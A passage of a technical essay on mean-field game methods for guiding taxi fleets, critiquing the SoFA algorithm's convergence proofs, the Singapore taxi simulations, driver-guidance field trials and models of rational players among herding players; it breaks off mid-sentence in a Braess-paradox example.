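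The shortcut introduces an error, because SoFA uses expected numbers and actual numbers vary. Suppose two zones have one customer each and two taxis each pick a zone by tossing a coin. The expected number is one taxi per zone, so the predicted outcome is that both find a passenger. But half the time they pick the same zone and one stays empty, so on average 25 per cent of the predicted trips don't happen. With 100 taxis in total and 50 customers in each zone, the shortfall is about 4 per cent, and with 8,000 taxis and 4,000 customers in each zone it is about 0.4 per cent.

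This is the usual pattern, in which the error falls with the square root of the number of agents. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove a bound of that form for how much an agent in a finite population could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy. However, a large population alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. When movement depends on the distribution, one period's error can feed into the next, and they construct games in which the number of agents needed doubles with each extra period. For 48 periods, that would be on the order of 280 trillion agents. These are worst cases, and a taxi fleet is probably nothing like them, because passengers' trips scatter the taxis again.

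### Why SoFA uses soft-max

An exact solution to a Markov decision process normally assigns a single action to each state, so the responses can jump between rounds and their average may take many rounds to settle. SoFA therefore replaces the maximum in the planning step with a *soft-max*, which gives the logit form of quantal response. A small change in the distribution then changes the response only modestly.

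Varakantham and colleagues timed two versions of fictitious play on artificial cities with 40 zones. The version with exact responses took 3,216 seconds on average, and the soft-max version took 171. On larger problems, the exact version didn't finish within three hours.

The soft-max version converges to something slightly different, though. With λ = 1 in the two-zone city, a driver who follows the computed policy goes to B almost a third of the time, although taxis in A earn 0.77 more, and so gives up about 0.24 per shift compared with always choosing A. In general a soft-max plan can lose up to (ln m)/λ per decision, where m is the number of available actions. For two zones and λ = 1, that is 0.69, so the actual loss is well inside the bound. For 79 zones it is 4.37 per half-hour, which is a lot if fares are around 10, and only a larger λ can tighten it. (In the two-zone city the noise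 happens to raise the fleet's takings from 800 to about 853, because it keeps some taxis out of the crowded zone. That is a reason not to read high average earnings as a sign that the algorithm has found an equilibrium.)

In *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2024) treat such fixed points as equilibria in their own right. They distinguish three kinds, depending on whether agents expect their own future choices to be noisy, exact or deliberately randomised. All three approach a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. At a fixed noise level, their algorithms reached the noisy equilibria, where an agent could still do better by playing an exact best response.

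### What the two propositions promise

Ahmed and colleagues prove two propositions about SoFA. The first applies to a population of locally rational and perfectly rational agents, in which the perfectly rational agents all have the same payoffs and movements. SoFA then converges to equilibrium policies for the perfectly rational agents, whatever the share of locally rational agents, provided that expected numbers can replace actual ones. The second applies to any mix of types. If SoFA converges, the perfectly rational agents have no incentive to deviate.

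The second proposition is easy to prove. If the average does not change when the new response is mixed in, then x = (kx + x̃)/(k + 1), so x = x̃. The policy is therefore a response to the distribution it helps to create. With an exact maximum, this is an equilibrium. But in the two-zone city an exact solver returns "everyone to A" or "everyone to B" and never the 75–25 split, so the algorithm would not stop. With a soft-max it can stop, but the resulting policy is only an approximate best response. Varakantham and colleagues therefore promise an *ε-equilibrium* for their version, in which no driver can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

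Computers rarely produce exactly equal numbers, so in practice a program stops when the change in the average flow falls below some tolerance. But each new response has a weight of only 1/(k + 1), so after 1,000 rounds it can shift the average flow by at most about a tenth of a per cent, even if the responses are still jumping from one zone to the other. Small changes late in a run are therefore weak evidence of convergence.

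### The error in the convergence proof

The first proposition, the more ambitious one, is that the algorithm will reach an equilibrium. Its proof relies on a known result, also cited by Varakantham and colleagues, that fictitious play converges in games that have a potential function, though not in all games. The proof therefore needs a potential function for DAAP, and Ahmed and colleagues propose the sum of all the agents' values.

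A direct calculation shows that this doesn't work. Two perfectly rational taxi drivers start at a depot without customers. Each chooses between zone A, where one customer will pay 10, and zone B, where one customer will pay 4. If they choose the same zone, each has an even chance of getting the customer there.

| | One taxi in each zone | Both taxis in A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings of the driver who moves from B to A | 4 | 5 | +1 |
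| Sum of both drivers' earnings | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Rosenthal's potential | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 5 = 15 | +1 |

The sum falls by 4, when it should have risen by 1, the driver's own gain. Rosenthal's potential, the same function Φ as in the two-zone city, rises by 1.

The same failure occurs in congestion games generally. If the sum of payoffs changed only by the deviator's gain, nobody else's payoff could change. The sum is therefore a potential only when agents impose no externalities on each other, and in a congestion game they do. If the sum were a potential, the outcome with the highest total would also be an equilibrium. Here the highest total is 14, but the only equilibrium has both taxis in A, for a total of 10.

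The proof is by induction on the number of periods. With one period left, everyone's payoff depends on where the taxis already are, so one driver's choice affects nobody else and the claim holds. The induction step applies the claim to the remaining periods. But the claim compares two policies from the same starting distribution, and by the next period the driver's own move has changed the distribution, so the other drivers' terms, which the proof cancels, are no longer equal.

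The DDAP paper uses the same sum and the same argument. *Decision Support for Assorted Populations in Uncertain and Congested Environments* (Varakantham, Ahmed and Cheng, 2013) still describes its techniques as converging to equilibrium. The calculation removes the reason for believing that SoFA must converge, but it doesn't prove that SoFA fails to. SoFA would converge in the two-taxi game, for example, because A is the better choice whatever the other driver does.

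### What survives in a one-shot game

For a static congestion game, Rosenthal's potential repairs the proof. A level-0 agent's choice does not depend on the rational agents, so level-0 agents act as a fixed load on each resource. If resource r carries m_r of them, the next rational agent to arrive finds m_r + 1 users there. The rational agents are then playing an ordinary congestion game with shifted payoffs, and it has the potential

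$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r} u_r(m_r + k),$$

where n_r is the number of rational agents on r and u_r(j) is the payoff there with j users in total.

With a greedy third taxi that always goes to A, the potential in the example is 10/2 + 10/3 = 8.33 if both rational drivers also go to A, 5 + 4 = 9 if one goes to A and the other to B, and 4 + 2 = 6 if both go to B. The potential is highest when the rational drivers split up, and this is the equilibrium. The driver in B earns 4 and would earn 3.33 in A. This difference of 0.67 equals the drop in potential from 9 to 8.33 if that driver moved. If the level-0 agents choose at random, the same formula works with expected payoffs.

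In a one-shot game, then, the first proposition's conclusion is right for any share of level-0 agents. It also extends further than Ahmed and colleagues claim. A level-2 agent responds to its beliefs about levels 0 and 1 and ignores what the rational agents actually do. One can therefore compute the behavior of an entire cognitive hierarchy, starting from level 0, and treat it as a fixed load. The argument fails only for heuristics that react to the rational agents, such as following the majority or adjusting to yesterday's traffic.

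A smooth potential makes fictitious play converge. In round k the average policy moves about 1/k of the way towards a best response. This raises the potential by roughly 1/k times what agents could still gain by responding exactly, minus an error of order 1/k². The sum of 1/k over all rounds is infinite, while the sum of 1/k² is finite. If the possible gain stayed above some positive level, the potential would therefore eventually exceed its maximum, which is impossible.

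### When others decide where a driver ends up

The repair extends to many periods if each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, and possibly on chance. For example, a commuter who turns left at a junction reaches the next street even if it is crowded, though the trip takes longer. Level-0 agents are then a fixed load in each period, and the potentials of the separate periods sum to a potential for the whole game. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves this for finite numbers of players, and Liu and colleagues prove a version for large populations.

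Taxis violate the condition because whether a driver gets a passenger, and hence where she goes, depends on how many others are waiting. Greedy drivers also stop being a fixed load. Their policy is fixed, but when a rational driver takes a passenger from a greedy one, that changes where the greedy driver is for the rest of the day.

A second small calculation shows that a potential may no longer exist. Two taxis are at a depot. At the station, one customer will pay 10 for a ride to a suburb where there are no more customers. A driver who waits at the station but doesn't get this customer can go on to the harbour, where another customer pays 4. In that situation, driver 1 plans to go to the harbour and driver 2 plans to go home. Driver 2's plan is poor, but a potential has to work for every policy. Suppose the drivers now change their decisions one at a time.

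| Step | Change in the mover's expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes to the station | +10 |
| Driver 2 goes there too | +5 |
| Driver 1 stays at the depot after all | −7 |
| Driver 2 stays at the depot after all | −10 |

In the third step, driver 1 gives up an even chance of 10 and an even chance of 4. After four steps both drivers are back where they began, so any potential function must return to its original value. But the changes add up to −2, so no potential function exists. The movement rule causes this. If driver 1 could serve the harbour whether or not she had taken a passenger first, the changes would be +14, +5, −9 and −10, which add up to zero.

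*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses a test of this kind to show that a prisoner's dilemma played over several stages has no potential either, even though every stage does. So finding a potential in each stage isn't enough to show that the whole game has one.

Liu and colleagues give a weaker condition that rescues the potential in large populations. Movement may depend on the distribution, as long as a few extra agents in one place do not change, on balance, how many of the others go to each destination. The taxi rule can be checked against it by differentiating the formula for P. In a zone with more taxis than customers, one extra taxi changes the number of other taxis that go to s′ by

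$$\frac{C}{d}\left(\text{share of drivers who intend to go to } s' - \text{share of customers bound for } s'\right).$$

Suppose every driver who stays empty at the station, which has 60 customers and 100 taxis, heads for the harbour. An extra taxi takes another driver's fare with probability 0.6, and two-thirds of the customers want the airport, so it diverts 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of a taxi from the airport to the harbour. In such a zone, the effect vanishes only if empty taxis go to each destination in the same proportions as passengers. Where customers outnumber taxis, an extra taxi takes no one's fare and the condition holds. The problem therefore arises only in zones where taxis outnumber customers, which are the zones where congestion matters.

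### Approximate potentials

When the condition on movement fails but each period still has a potential, maximising the sum of those potentials can give an approximate equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that any two actions agents use in the same state then differ in value by at most ε, and they give ways to bound ε. In their numerical tests, ε was zero when the condition held, jumped to a positive value as soon as it failed, and then grew little as the violation became worse. The guarantee covers only actions in use, so an action that nobody takes could still be better. Taxi fleets may not even have a potential in each period, because an empty taxi's driving cost depends on where it goes, which breaks the symmetry that Liu and colleagues assume.

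*Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) measures how far a game is from having a potential by a number α, the largest gap between a player's gain from deviating and the resulting change in an approximate potential function. For congestion games in which total use of the resources drives a common state, the paper's bound on α shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of players N grows. But the bound also grows with the number of states, which would be enormous for a fleet of 8,000 taxis because the common state would have to record how many taxis are in every zone. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, proves that players in Markov α-potential games can learn from their own costs alone, and that their average incentive to deviate falls over time towards a floor that depends partly on α.

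### Monotone games

Fictitious play can also converge without any potential. The usual condition in mean-field games is *monotonicity*. Suppose the part of the payoff that depends on the crowd is r(x, μ), where x is an agent's state and μ the distribution of agents. The game is monotone if, for any two distributions μ and μ′,

$$\sum_x \big(\mu(x) - \mu'(x)\big)\big(r(x,\mu) - r(x,\mu')\big) \le 0.$$

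In words, places that gain agents tend to become less attractive. If the two-zone city goes from a 75–25 split to 60–40, zone A loses 15 taxis while its earnings rise by 2, which contributes −30. Zone B gains 15 taxis and its earnings stay at 8, which contributes nothing. The sum is negative, as required. The condition still holds with a fixed load of heuristic agents, because that load appears in both distributions and cancels from the difference.

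In *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) track the *exploitability* of the average policy, which is what one agent could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else keeps to the policy. In a monotone game, exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t under a continuous-time version of fictitious play. They conjecture a slower rate of 1/√t for the step-by-step version that computers run. *Finite mean field games* (2018) had already proved that a step-by-step version converges when costs are monotone. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) extends the continuous-time argument to several interacting populations, a natural setting for agents of several types.

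Yardim and colleagues show that without monotonicity, computing an equilibrium of a finite-horizon mean-field game can be as hard as computing one in an arbitrary game with many players, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general algorithm. This is true even when agents' movement between states doesn't depend on the population distribution. The difficulty is most likely to arise in games with strategic complements, because an option there becomes more attractive as more agents choose it.

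Taxi fleets have the kind of congestion that monotonicity describes. But the proof by Perrin and colleagues also assumes that the distribution of agents does not affect how they move, so it applies to the commuter at the junction but not to the taxi driver at the station.

### Convergence through noise

A third approach also works when movement depends on the distribution, but it requires agents to be less rational. If the response is noisy enough, a change in the distribution causes a smaller change in the next distribution, so repeating the loop must converge. Eich and colleagues prove this for the simple loop without averaging. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) proves it for fictitious play too, in a model where agents are also unsure of the starting distribution.

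The two-zone city illustrates how much noise the theorem may require. With λ = 1 and no averaging, the fleet ends up alternating between 12 taxis in A and nearly 100. With λ = 0.25, the loop settles at about 61 taxis in A. But taxis in A then earn 1.8 more than those in B, and a driver who follows the policy earns about 0.70 less than one who always chooses A, almost three times the shortfall at λ = 1. The theorem thus applies most easily to agents furthest from perfectly rational. Averaging lets SoFA settle at λ = 1 in this example, and it may well do so in far more complicated fleets, as it did on all the Singapore problems, but there is no general proof for nearly rational drivers whose movements depend on each other.

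A planner can check the outcome without one. After the last round, she holds the computed distribution fixed, solves one driver's planning problem with an exact maximum instead of a soft-max, and compares the result with what the policy earns. The difference is the policy's exploitability, and finding it takes about as much computation as one more round of SoFA. The check still uses expected numbers of taxis, and it is only as accurate as the model of the heuristic drivers' behavior.

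## The Singapore taxi experiments

To compute an equilibrium policy for part of a fleet, a planner must know how the other drivers behave. Ahmed and colleagues (2012) estimated rules for drivers' behavior from the movements of taxis in Singapore. They then simulated fleets in which some drivers follow SoFA's policy and the others follow the estimated rules.

### Inferring the drivers' levels of reasoning

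The estimates come from GPS traces of close to 8,000 taxis between 6 and 9 a.m. on 30 working days. Drivers of empty taxis choose where to go, so their moves from one place to another reveal something about how they think. Ahmed and colleagues split the data into ten three-day blocks, each with about 90,000 such moves, and analysed one block at a time.

The method, iterative Bayesian inference, starts by treating every level of reasoning from 0 to 4 as equally likely for every driver. Level-0 drivers are noisily greedy, not purely random. Given where the taxis actually were, the method computes how likely a driver at each level was to make each observed move, and updates the probabilities. If a level-1 driver would make a certain move with probability 0.6 and a level-0 driver with probability 0.2, observing that move triples the odds that the driver is level 1 rather than level 0. Averaging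 the probabilities over all drivers gives the share of each level in the population. Drivers at higher levels respond to those shares, so their predicted moves change, and the procedure repeats with the new shares.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 20% | 17% |
| Level 1 | 52% | 39% |
| Level 2 | 17% | 26% |
| Level 3 | 5% | 13% |
| Level 4 | 6% | 5% |
| Mean level, if the highest is 4 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
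| Mean level, if the highest is 5 | 1.35 | 1.58 |

All four means lie between 1 and 2, the range that Camerer, Ho and Chong found for many laboratory games, but the shares don't follow the Poisson distribution in their model. In the λ = 1 case, a Poisson distribution with the same mean would put about 29 per cent of drivers at level 0 and 36 per cent at level 1.

The estimates are less certain than their reported margins of 0.04 or 0.05 suggest. Changing λ from 1 to 3 raises the mean by up to 0.29, and Ahmed and colleagues chose λ rather than estimating it. The method also assigns every driver a level, even one who drives by habit or is gradually heading home. They checked the fitted model by comparing its average revenue, $280 a day, with the $283 in the data, but this is a weak test because very different rules produce similar averages in Singapore. Ahmed and colleagues call for a more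 rigorous study with more data.

In a simpler analysis of such traces, Varakantham and colleagues found that the share of drivers heading into a zone correlates with the zone's share of outgoing trips (R² = 0.67), and took this as a sign of quantal response. However, a fleet in equilibrium would also send more taxis where there are more customers, so the correlation doesn't distinguish quantal response from equilibrium.

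### Fleets in which everyone follows one rule

The simulations cover synthetic cities and Singapore. For the synthetic cities, Ahmed and colleagues varied the map, the mix of offices, homes, hospitals and entertainment, the number of taxis, the demand and the length of the rush hour. They present results for 40 zones. The Singapore data cover 79 zones, 48 half-hour periods and about 8,000 taxis. The customer flows, fares and costs come from six months of a taxi company's records. Heuristic drivers look ahead one period, four periods or the whole day.

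The results appear only in graphs, so the ranges below are read from the axes. The average payoff is higher when the whole fleet follows SoFA's policy than when it follows any of the heuristic rules, in both the synthetic cities and Singapore. The Singapore payoff axis runs only from 280 to 305, so the gain there is at most about 9 per cent. Starvation, the number of customers who find no taxi, is also lowest under SoFA, but its axis runs from 76,000 to 86,000, so even the best policy leaves tens of thousands of customers without a taxi. Some of this is probably unavoidable, since the model lets each taxi take at most one fare per half-hour.

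The exception is the minimum payoff. In a synthetic city with a population of 4,000, heuristic drivers with λ = 1 who plan for the whole day have a slightly higher minimum than SoFA drivers. Varakantham and colleagues found the same for some of their greedy rules at that population. They suggest this is because most taxis are idle when demand is that low, and because their algorithm maximises average revenue, not the minimum. Ahmed and colleagues describe SoFA's minimum as "orders of magnitude higher" with a population of 8,000 and λ = 3. But the axis for these payoffs runs from −40 to 10, and ratios mean little for numbers on both sides of zero.

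Heuristic fleets do better when they look further ahead, and they do better at λ = 1 than at λ = 3. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that fleets do worse at λ = 3 because they have a larger share of high-level drivers. The difference could also come from λ itself, because drivers with a lower λ choose less precisely and spread out more, which kept some of them out of the crowded zone in the two-zone city. The two explanations are hard to separate because the level shares and λ change together.

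Varakantham and colleagues ran only fleets of this uniform kind, on a map of Singapore with 83 zones, and compared their equilibrium policy with greedier rules. Under these rules, drivers either chose at random among the few zones with the best immediate payoffs, chose by quantal response to immediate payoffs, or chose the best response to the other taxis' current positions, looking one step ahead. A driver in the equilibrium fleet earned about S$40 a day more than one using the best greedy rule, and the fleet served about 5,000 more people. In the later study, where the rivals could reason about each other and plan for the day, the gap was at most about $25. So the gain from computing an equilibrium depends a good deal on how naive the alternative is.

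Neither study computed the best possible allocation of taxis, so the price of anarchy in Singapore is unknown. In the two-zone city, equilibrium serves more customers than an all-greedy fleet but fewer than some mixtures of rational and random drivers. The Singapore results resemble the comparison with greedy drivers, which makes sense because more than half of the simulated heuristic drivers are at level 0 or 1 and either ignore other drivers or underestimate how well they reason.

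### Fleets with 20 or 80 per cent rational drivers

In the mixed fleets, 20 or 80 per cent of the drivers follow SoFA's policy. The others use the inferred levels of reasoning and plan for the whole day.

| | Synthetic cities | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | Higher for SoFA drivers at both shares | Higher for SoFA drivers at both shares |
| Minimum payoff | Higher for SoFA drivers when they are 20% of the fleet | Almost equal between the groups |
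| Starvation | Falls as the SoFA share rises | Falls as the SoFA share rises |

The rational (SoFA) drivers earn more on average than the heuristic drivers, and the gap is wider when there are few rational drivers. As the heuristic share rises from 20 to 80 per cent, rational drivers earn more and heuristic drivers earn less, so heuristic drivers are better off in a fleet with many rational drivers.

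These effects are modest in Singapore. Average payoffs for both groups, at both shares, lie between 285 and 315, so the advantage is at most about a tenth. Starvation stays between 76,000 and 79,000, so quadrupling the number of rational drivers reduces it by less than 4 per cent.

The finding on minimum payoffs is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the Singapore graph runs from 0 to 400, so a gap of 10 dollars would be hard to see, though it would fill a third of the graph of average payoffs. Second, the two groups differ in size, and the worst result among 6,400 drivers will tend to be lower than the worst among 1,600, even if all of them follow the same rule. In the synthetic cities, SoFA's advantage in minimum payoff is reported for the case in which SoFA drivers are the smaller group, so group size may explain some of it.

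### Does following the policy always pay?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that following the computed policy is useful for any driver, on all three measures and whatever the other drivers do. Their simulations support this for average payoff. The size of the advantage is more informative than its direction, since a driver who knows where thousands of others will be, and best-responds, should do at least as well as they do. For minimum payoff in Singapore, the evidence shows no clear benefit. Lower starvation benefits customers, not the driver who follows the policy.

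The advantage was also measured only in the model that produced the policy. Ahmed and colleagues assume that every driver knows the demand in each zone and period, whereas a real guidance system has to forecast it. The test puts SoFA at a disadvantage in one respect, because the simulated heuristic drivers plan a whole day ahead, while the levels were inferred on the assumption that drivers look only one five-minute period ahead. This mismatch also means nobody has shown that the simulated drivers behave like the real ones outside the morning rush.

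Two fleet mixes are too few to show how the rational drivers' advantage changes with the share of heuristic drivers. In the two-zone city, rational drivers earn the same as greedy ones when 20 per cent of the fleet is greedy, and 0.50 more when 80 per cent is. The whole difference appears after the greedy share passes 75 per cent, though those two points alone would suggest a steady rise. In Singapore, unlike the two-zone city, SoFA drivers keep an advantage even when they are 80 per cent of the fleet, so they don't fully make up for the heuristic drivers' mistakes. One likely reason is that heuristic drivers pay for long empty trips that a rational driver would avoid, and repositioning the other taxis can't recover that cost.

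SoFA settled on every mixed problem, even though no proof covers these mixtures. The most doubtful assumption is that heuristic drivers never change their behaviour, however much better their colleagues do.

### Self-interested and obedient drivers in Manhattan

Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated another mixed fleet, with 500 ride-hailing drivers, 29 zones and one day of demand from New York taxi records. The simple drivers in this study follow the platform's instructions. The others are run by language models, each of which maximises its own driver's net income and may decline an offer to move to another zone, or move without an offer. These drivers approximate rational agents, although nobody checked that their choices are best responses.

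The platform uses one of two policies to move idle drivers. The reactive policy sends them to zones that have just lost customers, and the anticipatory policy uses a forecast and makes fewer, cheaper offers. Wang and Fielbaum compare each group's income with what it earned when all 500 drivers obeyed, which avoids mistaking a gap between the groups for harm. The ranges below cover runs where the self-interested drivers knew the platform's rules and runs where they didn't.

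| Platform's policy | Self-interested drivers | Their change in daily income | Obedient drivers' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 100 of 500 | +$7 to +$21 | −$3 to −$5 |
| Reactive | 250 of 500 | +$6 to +$8 | −$6 to −$7 |
| Reactive | All 500 | At most +$3 | – |
| Anticipatory | 100 of 500 | +$87 to +$90 | +$2 to +$3 |
| Anticipatory | 250 of 500 | +$71 to +$73 | +$2 to +$10 |
| Anticipatory | All 500 | +$51 to +$56 | – |

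As in Singapore, self-interested drivers do better than obedient ones, their advantage shrinks as their number grows, and more passengers get a ride. The effect on obedient drivers depends on the policy they follow. Under the reactive policy, they are already moving to busy zones, so self-interested drivers mostly take fares from them. Under the anticipatory policy, many obedient drivers sit in quiet zones, and a self-interested driver who leaves such a zone usually finds a passenger nobody else would have served. Each unpaid move adds 0.82 to 1.40 trips to the market under the anticipatory policy, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 under the reactive one.

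The Manhattan results also show that a driver who follows advice isn't necessarily rational. SoFA's policy is meant to be the best for the individual driver, but a platform that plans for its own profit may give advice that a rational driver should ignore.

### Real drivers and real advice

The Singapore group later built a guidance app, and *Taxis strike back* (Cheng, Jha and Rajendram, 2018) reports a road test of it. The app recommends zones that raise the fleet's total revenue and allows for drivers who don't use it, so it isn't a direct test of SoFA. In a simulation with 24,000 taxis, guided drivers made more trips than unguided ones at every share of guided drivers from 5 per cent upwards, but the margin shrank as that share grew.

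In the field trial, 361 drivers used the app over five months. When they followed the guidance most of the time before a trip, they searched for an average of 7.33 minutes, compared with 9.34 minutes before other trips, a reduction of 22 per cent. Between midnight and 6 a.m., the averages were 10.67 and 15.61 minutes respectively. According to the project's page, *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers*, the trial eventually reached 500 drivers and the reduction was 34 per cent.

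These figures probably overstate the benefit. Cheng and colleagues paid drivers to use the app and to follow it, yet only 1.3 per cent of trips counted as guided, and drivers chose when to comply. Measured compliance also depends partly on how long the search lasts. A driver who finds a passenger at once inside the recommended zone has followed the guidance for the whole search, while a driver on a long search has more time to stray from it. This seems to affect their own regression, which predicts a search of 22.8 minutes when a driver follows the guidance a tenth of the time, more than twice the average for trips that didn't count as guided. Following good advice for a few minutes is unlikely to lengthen a search that much.

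A study in Yokohama shows how far such comparisons can mislead. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, examined 520 taxi drivers who had free access to an app that suggests routes with high predicted demand. Drivers turned the app on when customers were scarce, so searches with it on lasted longer on average (15.6 minutes) than searches without it (11.7 minutes). When Kanazawa and colleagues compared each driver's searches with and without the app, controlling for place, date and hour, they found that the app shortened searches by 5 per cent. The reduction was 7 per cent for less skilled drivers and about zero for highly skilled ones.

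So the drivers whom a model would class as heuristic differ in how close they come to good decisions, and some have little to gain from a computed policy. Those with the most to gain may not want one either. In Yokohama, 61 per cent of the drivers never turned the app on, and the others used it so little that it was on in only 5 per cent of searches. The University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), a press release on the published version, calls it puzzling that so many less skilled drivers did not use the app.

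*Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform were less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when their peers were going elsewhere. Experience and good results from the algorithm weakened the tendency to copy others. *i-Rebalance* (2024) surveyed 99 drivers for the Chinese platform Didi and found that whether they accept a recommendation depends on their own preferences, the expected income and how obedient they generally are.

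### Heuristic drivers who learn

Drivers who copy their peers or learn from results violate the assumption that heuristic behaviour stays fixed. If SoFA drivers visibly earned more, some of the others would presumably start following the policy, and the advantage would shrink, as it does in the simulations. Bad results could lead drivers to abandon the policy.

Brar, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Control of Adherence in Participation-Coupled Vehicle Rebalancing Systems*, model this feedback. Each driver's trust x in the platform is the chance of finding a passenger that past experience suggests, and the driver follows the platform's recommendation with that probability. If the platform recommends going out to work with probability u, and a driver who ignores it goes out with probability p, the share of drivers on the road is

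$$q = (1 - x)\,p + x\,u.$$

More drivers on the road means a lower chance of a passenger for each, which reduces trust until it matches the actual chance.

In one example, there are 100 drivers, an average of 50 customers and p = 0.5. If the platform always tells drivers to go out, trust settles at about 62 per cent and 81 drivers turn up, enough to serve nearly everyone. If it recommends going out only half the time, 50 drivers turn up and trust settles at about 94 per cent. But customers go unserved on busy days, and the average number served falls to about 47. Brar and colleagues prove that, in general, a constant recommendation can't maximise both trust and the number of customers served.

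Planning for imperfect trust can help a great deal in simulation. An earlier study, *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (Brar, Su and colleagues, 2024), used New York taxi data to compare a planner that tracks each driver's preferences and trust with four planners that assume full obedience. The first served 28 per cent more demand and raised drivers' profits by 26 per cent on average. However, the simulated drivers behave exactly as that planner assumes, which favours it in the comparison. SoFA has the same advantage in the Singapore experiments.

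A randomised trial could measure both compliance and the effect on everyone else. He and Xiahou (2025) registered one, *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making*, with 8,000 taxi drivers in a Chinese city. Many drivers there queue at airports and stations although they would earn more per hour elsewhere. Some drivers get demand forecasts, some get feedback on what different strategies earn, and a control group gets neither. J-PAL's *Errors, Efforts, and Earnings*, which describes the project as funded in 2026, lists 9,000 drivers and adds a staggered rollout to measure spillovers onto other drivers. No results have been published yet.

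## Rational players among players who follow the majority

The simulated taxi drivers in Singapore followed the same rule whatever their colleagues did. Drivers who copy the majority are harder to plan around, because the rational drivers' own choices affect what the majority does. In *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues work out what can happen in such a population. In their model, a share α of a very large population is rational, and the remaining 1 − α are herders, who follow the majority regardless of payoffs.

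### An equilibrium with a herd

Let μ_i be the share of the whole population that takes action i, and let μ_i^R be the share of the rational players who take it. An *α-rational Nash equilibrium* satisfies two conditions. Rational players use only actions that are best responses to μ, the behaviour of everybody, herders included. The herders are all on the most common action, so that

$$\mu_i = \alpha\,\mu_i^R + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ is the most common action}],$$

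where the last factor is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. A herder could often gain by switching, but doesn't look.

Suppose 60 of the 100 taxi drivers in the two-zone city are herders. If they are all in zone A, 15 rational drivers join them and 25 go to B, which gives the usual 75–25 split, and everyone earns 8. But the herders could also all be in B, and they would stay there because B has more drivers even if every rational driver goes to A. The 40 rational drivers in A then earn 10 each, the 60 herders earn 5.33 each (320 in total), and the 100 drivers together earn 720 instead of 800.

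The payoffs don't determine which of these two outcomes occurs. If fewer than half the drivers are herders, only the 75–25 split is possible, because the herd can't make B the busier zone by itself. Between half and three-quarters, either outcome is possible. Above three-quarters, the 75–25 split is impossible because the herd is larger than the number of drivers it places in A. With 80 herders, the fleet earns 760 if they are in A and only 520 if they are in B.

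### Which equilibria survive

The main theorem relates these equilibria to the classical ones, where everyone is rational. If N₁ is the set of classical equilibria, the set with a rational share α is

$$\mathcal N_\alpha = (\mathcal N_1 \setminus \mathcal M_\alpha) \cup \mathcal P_\alpha .$$

M_α contains the distributions in which every action has less than 1 − α of the players. Classical equilibria in M_α disappear because the herders alone would give any action they chose more players than it has in the equilibrium. P_α contains the new equilibria, which are the distributions in which only herders play the most common action and every other action in use is a best response.

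With n actions, the most common one always has at least 1/n of the players. If α exceeds 1 − 1/n, the herders make up less than 1/n of the population. They can therefore all play the most common action of any classical equilibrium, with rational players making up the rest, and they are never the only players choosing it. The equilibria are then exactly the classical ones, so the rational players fully offset the herders' effect.

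The share of rational players needed for this guarantee rises quickly with the number of actions. It is more than half with two actions and 98.7 per cent with the 79 zones of the Singapore study. If demand were spread evenly over those zones, each would have about 1.3 per cent of the taxis in equilibrium. If 5 per cent of the taxis all went to one zone, the other drivers could not offset the excess. If the same 5 per cent chose zones at random, they would add only 0.06 per cent of the fleet to each zone.

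Below the threshold the equilibria may or may not change, and Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues expect some changes that their own definition rules out. In one example, customers choose among three products, and everyone agrees that the first is best and the third worst, so rational customers all buy the first. The paper states that once a third of the customers herd, there is also an equilibrium in which the herders all buy the second. But if 40 per cent herd, the other 60 per cent buy the first product, so it outsells the second and the herders would switch to it. The extra equilibrium exists only if at least half the customers herd. The same error affects the paper's results for the two games below when α is above one-half. A smaller herd can keep to its own action only if the rational players are spread over several others.

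If at least half the population follows the majority, then for any action, however bad, there is an equilibrium in which all the followers choose it. When the followers all choose that action, they act as a fixed load, and the rational players have an ordinary game among themselves, which has an equilibrium. Whatever the rational players do in that equilibrium, the followers' action remains the most common.

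A second theorem shows that rational players always earn at least as much as herders, since they could copy the herd. Herders therefore earn at most the population's average payoff, which cannot exceed the best average the game allows. If the equilibrium is also a classical one, both groups earn the same.

The paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that rational players always benefit from the presence of herders, which doesn't follow. The claim is roughly true where players get in each other's way, as taxis do, but it can fail where they help each other. Suppose a security update is worth 1 to whoever installs it, and also gives every computer owner a benefit equal to the share of owners who have installed it. If everyone is rational, everyone installs it and gets 2. If nine owners in ten are herders and none of them has installed it, the rational owners still install it but get only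 1.1.

### A new road

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every traveller's journey worse. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues ask whether this still happens when many travellers follow the majority.

The travellers go from S to D through either A or B. Each route has one road with a fixed toll of 1 and one road whose cost is ρ times the share of travellers using it. The congested road comes first on route A and second on route B. If μ_A and μ_B are the shares on the two routes, the costs are 1 + ρμ_A and 1 + ρμ_B. Rational travellers divide evenly, and with ρ = 0.7 each has a cost of 1.35.

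Now add a free link from A to B. A traveller can take the first congested road, cross over and take the second, without paying a toll. This new route costs

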